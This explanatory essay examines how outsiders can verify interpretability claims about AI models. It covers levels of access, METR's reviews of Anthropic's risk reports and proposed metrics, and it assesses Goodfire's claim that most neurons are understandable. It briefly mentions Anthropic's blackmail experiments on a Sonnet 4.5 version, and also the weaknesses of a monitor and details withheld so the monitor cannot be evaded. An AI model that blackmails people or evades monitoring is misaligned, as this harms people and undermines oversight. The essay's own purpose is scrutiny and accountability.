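Most of the published evidence about Claude's internals comes from Anthropic, which owns the parameters, chooses the examples and sells the model. Other companies that keep their parameters private are in the same position. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and Anthropic has published plenty of unflattering details. For example, it reported that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, though nobody outside the company can repeat that count.

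A company could allow a useful check without releasing any parameters, by letting outsiders choose the prompts. Suppose it says that a method works on 80% of prompts. An outside group sends 20 prompts of its own, and the method works on only 10. If the method worked on 80% of prompts like these, it would succeed on 10 or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as working, and the outsiders would have to trust the company to run the method properly.

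### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the model behaves as described, and whether an explanation predicts its behaviour on new prompts | Any claim about activations |
| Recorded activations | Probes, feature labels and reconstruction error | Whether an activation affects the output |
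| Permission to change activations | Steering, patching and ablation, with the outsider's own controls | Anything that requires altering the parameters |
| Full parameters | Every experiment on the finished model, including comparisons with randomised copies | How training produced a behaviour |
| Training data and earlier versions as well | Which data led to a behaviour, and when it appeared | Little, if the outsider can afford the computing |

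Anyone could ask Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, but checking its answer required access to its activations. Repeating the swap that changed its output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" also requires permission to change those activations. Even someone with all of Opus 4.6's parameters would have needed its training data to find the half-translated examples that probably made it reply in Russian.

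People who can use a product may not have access to the model that a claim describes. Anthropic ran its main blackmail experiments on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 than the one it released, so customers couldn't have repeated them. Products that act as agents also combine a model with other software, known as a harness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, warned that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that reproducing a test may require the model's parameters. An outsider may therefore need both the harness and the parameters to check a claim about an agent.

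### What open-weight models can settle

Researchers have released code, dictionaries and transcoders for several open-weight models, so anyone can test the methods that companies use on closed ones. Neel Nanda's replication of some of the Jacobian lens findings, for example, shows that those findings aren't unique to Claude, but not that any particular reading of Claude is correct. A failed replication would also be hard to interpret, because the two models might work differently.

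Researchers need to be able to repeat an experiment on the same model because even careful researchers can disagree about it. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that they could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. If a company had kept the network private, the third study would have needed that company's permission.

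### Outsiders working inside a company

Outside researchers can gain access to a closed model by working with the company that owns it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. A deal could let Goodfire's researchers try their methods on OpenAI's closed models, but after an acquisition they would be checking their own employer's product.

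Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the people who assess its models. They need expertise in how evaluations go wrong, and they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The company announced that it had begun giving the kind of access its employees have to a team from METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's July incident. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

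Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the job under the rules for accountants.

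The objection about authority seems right, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The objection about ties is harder to settle. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked, which is some evidence that the ties haven't silenced it, but nobody knows what a reviewer with weaker ties would have written. Any outside review is still better than Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, which Anthropic included in its August 2026 risk report.

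### What private evidence did to METR's judgement

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a conclusion can depend on evidence the public can't see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

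The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic. A company can create this problem without wishing to mislead anyone. If it withholds descriptions of what its monitor missed because they might help someone evade it, it also withholds evidence of the monitor's weaknesses.

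Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact parts of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed before publication. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers can't know how many other reviews the company has blocked. The reviewers also read a report but couldn't repeat any experiments on the models' activations, so their review wasn't a replication.

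In November, METR published two assessments based on much deeper access. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

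So the better-informed assessment gave readers less of its evidence. METR was at least allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reviewer with the same access might therefore have disagreed, so a second opinion would be very useful. These two assessments are about AI speeding up AI research, but private evidence about a model's activations would raise the same difficulty.

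Some of METR's other work shows what readers can learn from the terms of a review:

- In March 2026, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Readers could see which parts they had to take on trust.
- In May, METR (2026) published both the original and an updated version of its review of another Anthropic risk report, and expected the company to revise the public report along the lines it described.
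- For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It could also query the model and see its written reasoning for ten business days. Anthropic could edit the published summary, which METR then approved. An evaluation on these terms couldn't have tested a claim about activations.

### Proposed standards, and what they would cost

Access is of limited use if reviewers don't agree on what to check. Barez and colleagues propose judging every interpretability method on five dimensions:

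- Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the measured effect of changing it.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified components account for. (Fidelity measures for dictionaries belong here.)
- Stability: whether the finding survives new random starts, different settings and paraphrased prompts.
- Causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
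- Human interpretability: whether people can understand the explanation and use it.

They also give formulas. For specificity, researchers change the components and measure the size of the effect on the target behaviour and on some control behaviours:

specificity = effect on the target / (effect on the target + effects on all the controls)

If the change moves refusal by 6 units and each of four other behaviours by 1, specificity is 6/10, or 0.6. With only one of those four as a control, it would be 6/7, or 0.86. A company could raise its score by testing fewer controls, so the score means little without a list of them.

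The score for consistency across paraphrases can also hide weak results. For a single prompt, it equals the square of the average effect divided by the average of the squared effects. If an intervention has effects of 4, 4 and 1 on three paraphrases, the score is 9/11, or 0.82, which sounds good even though the third effect is only a quarter the size of the others. Publishing the effect on each paraphrase would make such differences visible.

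Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics could be equally valid, that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies. For instance, checking a dictionary with five random starts for each of four settings means training 20 dictionaries instead of one. Studies with people also take many resources. One proposed measure is how much an explanation improves people's predictions of what the model will do. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct, researchers would need about 360 independent predictions with the explanation and 360 without it.

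Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can keep reviewing a paper after publication. It would collect failed replications, criticisms and partial results, which now end up in private messages and forum threads. They would base guidelines for auditors on what worked there. They also propose tracking which assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on. If someone later found that a feature labelled "security bypass" also fires on authorised work, people could look up every conclusion that relied on the label.

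They don't want the guidelines to become a definitive checklist, and they say nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. The main demand would be on researchers' time. The platform would be much less useful if few people took part, and it's not obvious who would do the unglamorous work of checking other people's results.

AI agents might do some of the checking. Khan and colleagues mention a 2026 project by Bai and colleagues in which agents check interpretability findings against the code, data and evidence behind them. This should cost far less than a human replication, provided the original researchers release those materials. But the agents must be able to run experiments reliably. In Khan and colleagues' study, the share of code runs that finished without an error ranged from 52% with GPT-5.4 to 93% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 93%, ten independent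 runs would all succeed only about half the time, although the agents could read the error message and try again. So when an agent fails to reproduce a result, the mistake may be the agent's. A successful reproduction would confirm a paper's numbers, but it wouldn't establish that "deception" is the right word for a feature.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose evaluating explanations from several perspectives in the philosophy of science. These criteria might help when several explanations fit the data equally well, as with the many perfect circuits for XOR. Applying them takes little computing but a lot of expert judgement, and experts may disagree. Barez and colleagues consider both this framework and the call for continuous reviewing largely conceptual, and argue that the field also needs concrete protocols and benchmarks.

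Barez and colleagues and Lan and colleagues agree on the basic steps of comparing with baselines, testing causes by intervening, and reporting failures as well as successes. Their agreement carries less weight because three people co-wrote both papers. None of the four proposals would by itself give anyone access to a closed model.

### What the law requires

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, number of parameters and training process for regulators. It also lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk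 assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

As adopted, neither law requires a company to explain how its model works internally or to publish the evidence for an interpretability claim. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### A disclosure list

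For now, companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose about interpretability findings. Readers can still check a report against the list below. The entries on the right are for an invented claim that adding one feature makes a model refuse more requests.

| What to disclose | Example of an adequate entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The version that customers have used since March |
| Prompts tried and failed | 60 tried; refusals rose on 41 and didn't rise on 19 |
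| Selection rule | Drawn at random from a published set; the three printed examples had the largest effects |
| Fidelity | Loss of 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the dictionary inserted and 5.0 with the layer set to its average |
| Controls | The feature raised refusals from 10% to 45%; the best of 20 random vectors of the same length raised them to 13% |
| Baselines | A one-sentence instruction raised refusals to 60% |
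| Repeats | The feature reappeared in four of five dictionaries trained from different random starts |
| Access | Company staff ran every experiment; an outside group chose 20 of the prompts and saw all the results |
| Withheld evidence | Eight prompts, for security reasons; refusals rose on three of them |

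## Worked assessment of the claim that most neurons can be understood

Cammarata's October 2026 essay for Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, got far more attention than interpretability research usually does. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Some readers hoped that companies could now find out why AI agents go rogue and stop it.

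The essay's central claim is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It makes a good worked example because it concerns open-weight models, which anyone can examine, and because others had published relevant tests by the end of November.

### The claim and the models behind it

The main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

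A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2 small, activations hardly go below zero. In most current models they can be strongly negative, because each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned lists of numbers, and SiLU is a function that barely changes large positive numbers and maps large negative ones close to zero. If the two products are 3 and −2, the activation is about −5.7. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the stream. A negative activation adds a multiple of the opposite of w, so positive and negative activations can serve different functions.

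"90% of poles" is therefore a weaker claim than "90% of neurons". If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even those could have two jobs in total. The remaining 2–4% of poles is also a large number. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so 2–4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure is rough because it depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. For example, a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. When he looked more closely at strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but he kept one because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without it.

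He contrasts the 90% with two results from 2023. The median neuron in a one-layer Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability, and in a project he started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. But the models, tools and tests have changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the neurons. Running the 2026 audit on an old model would help separate the effect of the models from that of the tools and tests.

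There is much less evidence for "trillions of parameters". The essay reports similar results for Kimi K3 and leaves the details to a companion paper. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper, came out on 10 November and studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 80 times as many. None of this evidence is about Claude or GPT-6, whose parameters outsiders can't download.

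### Keeping only the strongest activations

Neurons are easiest to describe where they fire strongly, so the claim depends on how much the weak activations matter. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the experts its router picks for a token contain 4,096 neurons in each layer. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

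Loss is a misleading scale for judging how much a method misses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that a method could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still change the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. As an illustration, on the made-up scaling curve used earlier for dictionaries, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 is equivalent to training with about a third of the compute (or between a fifth and a half, with the other loss floors tried there).

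A third would still be a good result. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 covered one layer and reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with 10% of the compute, whereas Goodfire's researchers removed activations in every layer. The comparison favors the neurons, though, because the 320 that remained kept their exact values, while a dictionary has to reconstruct every value.

The bigger limitation is that the loss can stay low even if nobody understands any of the 320 neurons. The experiment measures how concentrated the computation is, which can help researchers decide where to look. The neurons that are kept also differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons.

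An average over ordinary text can also hide damage to a particular ability. Tigges and colleagues restore the model's reasoning separately, by bringing back what they call double-negative activations.

The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert in each layer, which runs on every token and which the researchers left unchanged. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept was about 18% instead of 7.8%. When they ranked all the active neurons together, they had to keep 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise. So the concentration is real, but weaker than the 92.2% figure suggests.

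### What happens in other models

The same group ran this test on 23 open-weight models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. This result, from outside Goodfire, supports the company's view that large models are sparse.

But the number of neurons needed per token rose with model size in every dense family. In Qwen3, the family that Cammarata audited, it rose from about 31,000 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 187,000 in the 14-billion-parameter model. At one neuron label per second, a person would need 52 hours to read the labels for a single token in the larger model.

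This count doesn't refute the claim that most neurons are understandable, because each of the 187,000 neurons could still be understandable on its own. The count is also strict, since keeping the loss low means preserving everything that goes into a prediction, including grammar and style. Someone investigating why a model named the wrong city might need far fewer neurons. But the count does show that a large model isn't necessarily understandable just because its neurons are.

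The router's sorting made expert neurons look more selective in two other models. This effect may be smaller in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B because, as inneratom-ai note, the choice of expert there depends much less on what the token is.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then tested the descriptions in three ways, some more convincing than others.

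In the easiest test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text. Because of the base-rate problem explained earlier, if a neuron fired in 1 passage in 100 and the judge were right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, only 16% of its positive predictions would be correct.

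Random text is also an easy comparison. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A judge who knew only about Colorado would almost never make a mistake because of the tornadoes, since few random passages mention one. Closely related passages, such as ones about Utah, or about Denver without the state's name, would be a better test.

In a second test, Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to write new text, and the neurons fired more strongly on it than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is unlikely to happen by chance, so it shows that the description identifies something that makes the neuron fire, though the neuron may respond to other things as well.

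The most informative test put the description to work inside the model. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions. They then had a judge model use the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where it fires strongly, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

score = damage repaired by the simulation / most damage that could be repaired

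The simulation scored 73%, which is a share of the repairable damage and not of the total. If switching off a neuron did 100 units of damage and at most 80 were repairable, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation repaired about 58 units.

This is a small version of the tests that Leo Gao wants, in which an explanation has to replace part of the model's computation. It would be the figure to track in later work, since a vague description can't score well on it. But the 73% applies to single neurons. If researchers simulated a whole layer this way, the errors could cancel out or build up, and we can't tell which from the single-neuron score.

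The 90% figure would mean much more alongside the same auditors' percentage for random directions in Qwen3-32B. When Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in BERT, random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do, but the 90% comes from the separate audit.

### What a neuron contributes

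A description of when a neuron fires can miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at the vector that each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds to the residual stream. One neuron adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated triggers, a password cracker and a Gospel writer. An existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John".

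The researchers translated the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested these translations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. An output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so it doesn't need a new translation for each layer.

This is good evidence for part of Goodfire's position, and it comes from a different company's researchers using a different method. But the 1% figure covers only what a neuron adds at one moment, so it doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The lens also gives its readings as tokens, so it may be a poor guide to contributions that no single word expresses.

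Their result on facts is more mixed. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. So a person could interpret each neuron involved in recalling a fact, but would still have to work out how the neurons produce the answer together.

### The dispute over superposition

If Cammarata is right, much of the field misdiagnosed a problem and spent years on it. The early evidence that superposition made neurons unreadable came largely from InceptionV1, the image model that Cammarata had studied with Olah and others.

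According to *Media Monitor* (2026), newsroomamerica.com's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now says the model's well-known neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both. The 2020 study of InceptionV1 also described a circuit in which a car feature spread into a group of dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. He now writes that no later neuron reads that combination and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

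His better evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. This made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He and his colleagues had previously found almost no such neurons there. If the network had been mixing concepts because it was short of neurons, an improvement that added no neurons shouldn't have helped this much. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

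Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new jobs out of its original one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably say that it had two jobs. Part of the argument about whether neurons are "clean" is therefore about whether to count two jobs as one when the second developed sensibly from the first.

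The retraining results make a strong case for InceptionV1. They can't settle the matter for language models, which deal with far more concepts than an image classifier. The toy networks of 2022 showed that superposition can happen, but people disagree about where it happens in practice.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes an answer under which both sides are partly right. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. One reason is that the stream needs much more compression. In GPT-2 small, for instance, nearly 37,000 neurons across 12 layers write to the same 768 numbers. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and she doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. Finally,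 she notes that a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's parameters found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

This argument is a prediction, and a direct measurement could overturn it. If it is right, neurons could be readable while the residual stream they read from stays tangled. Probes, steering vectors and most activation-to-text tools work on the stream, so their users would still have to deal with that tangling.

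### Naming parts and explaining how they combine

The best-known objections came within days of the essay and before the companion paper. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and he thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda thought the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture.

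"Hunch" was harsh but close to the essay's own label, "a working hypothesis". It fits the claim about Kimi K3 better than it fits the companion paper, which contains measurements that others can try to repeat.

Hilton's 0.01% can be reconciled with the 90% figure because the two measure different things. Suppose 1,000 neurons matter to an answer, and someone can say what 900 of them do, or 90%. Those 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs, and if the same person can explain how 50 pairs interact, that is about 0.01% of the pairs. This isn't a fair estimate of anyone's understanding, since most pairs probably don't matter, and Hilton may have had something quite different in mind. There is no agreed way to count a model's inner workings, so his figure is best read as an expert's judgement of how much remains unexplained.

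Researchers can name a model's features without being able to explain how the model combines them. In the addition example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they could name the features for a number's last digit, but their account of how these features combined predicted 92 where the model answered 91.

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated meanings. In January, Arora and colleagues had already built a method for tracing circuits from neuron to neuron. Both are steps towards explaining how neurons work in combination, but knowing how a neuron interacts with those around it is still far from explaining why a model made a decision.

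According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He conceded that the news isn't a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. On that last point, he and his critics seem closer than the headlines suggested.

One practical way to assess the claim is to ask what the descriptions let someone predict. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests checking whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt. Several tools failed a similar comparison when Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict the effects of editing prompts. testingthewaters also asks which texts Goodfire used, and wants to see results on several kinds of text, including jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety teams most need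 help with these cases, and descriptions written from ordinary text are most likely to fail on them.

### Verdicts

The modest version of the claim, that a person can usually say what a neuron in Qwen3-32B responds to when it fires strongly, is probably true. The exact 90% deserves little weight until someone outside Goodfire has repeated the audit, and inneratom-ai have said that a labelling study is next. A stricter definition of "one job" could easily lower the figure, but a drop to near the 1.7% of 2023 would be surprising.

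The claim that neurons are a workable alternative to trained dictionaries has the best support, because three groups reached similar conclusions on different open-weight models. But neurons aren't the best choice for every job. Shone and Dunlap found that they are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

The claim plausibly extends to models with trillions of parameters, but this is unproven. Sparsity held up across the sizes that outsiders tested, the largest of which was 35 billion parameters. Publishing the Kimi K3 audit, with its sample size and a random-direction control, would do a lot to settle this.

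Cammarata makes a good case that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1, and a reasonable case that it matters less in MLP neurons than people thought. The case doesn't extend to the residual stream.

People were most excited by the version of the claim that says researchers now understand how large models think and can therefore make them safe. Nothing published by the end of November supports that version, and Cammarata doesn't go that far. Even with a correct label for every neuron, a safety team would still have to work out what hundreds of thousands of them do together.
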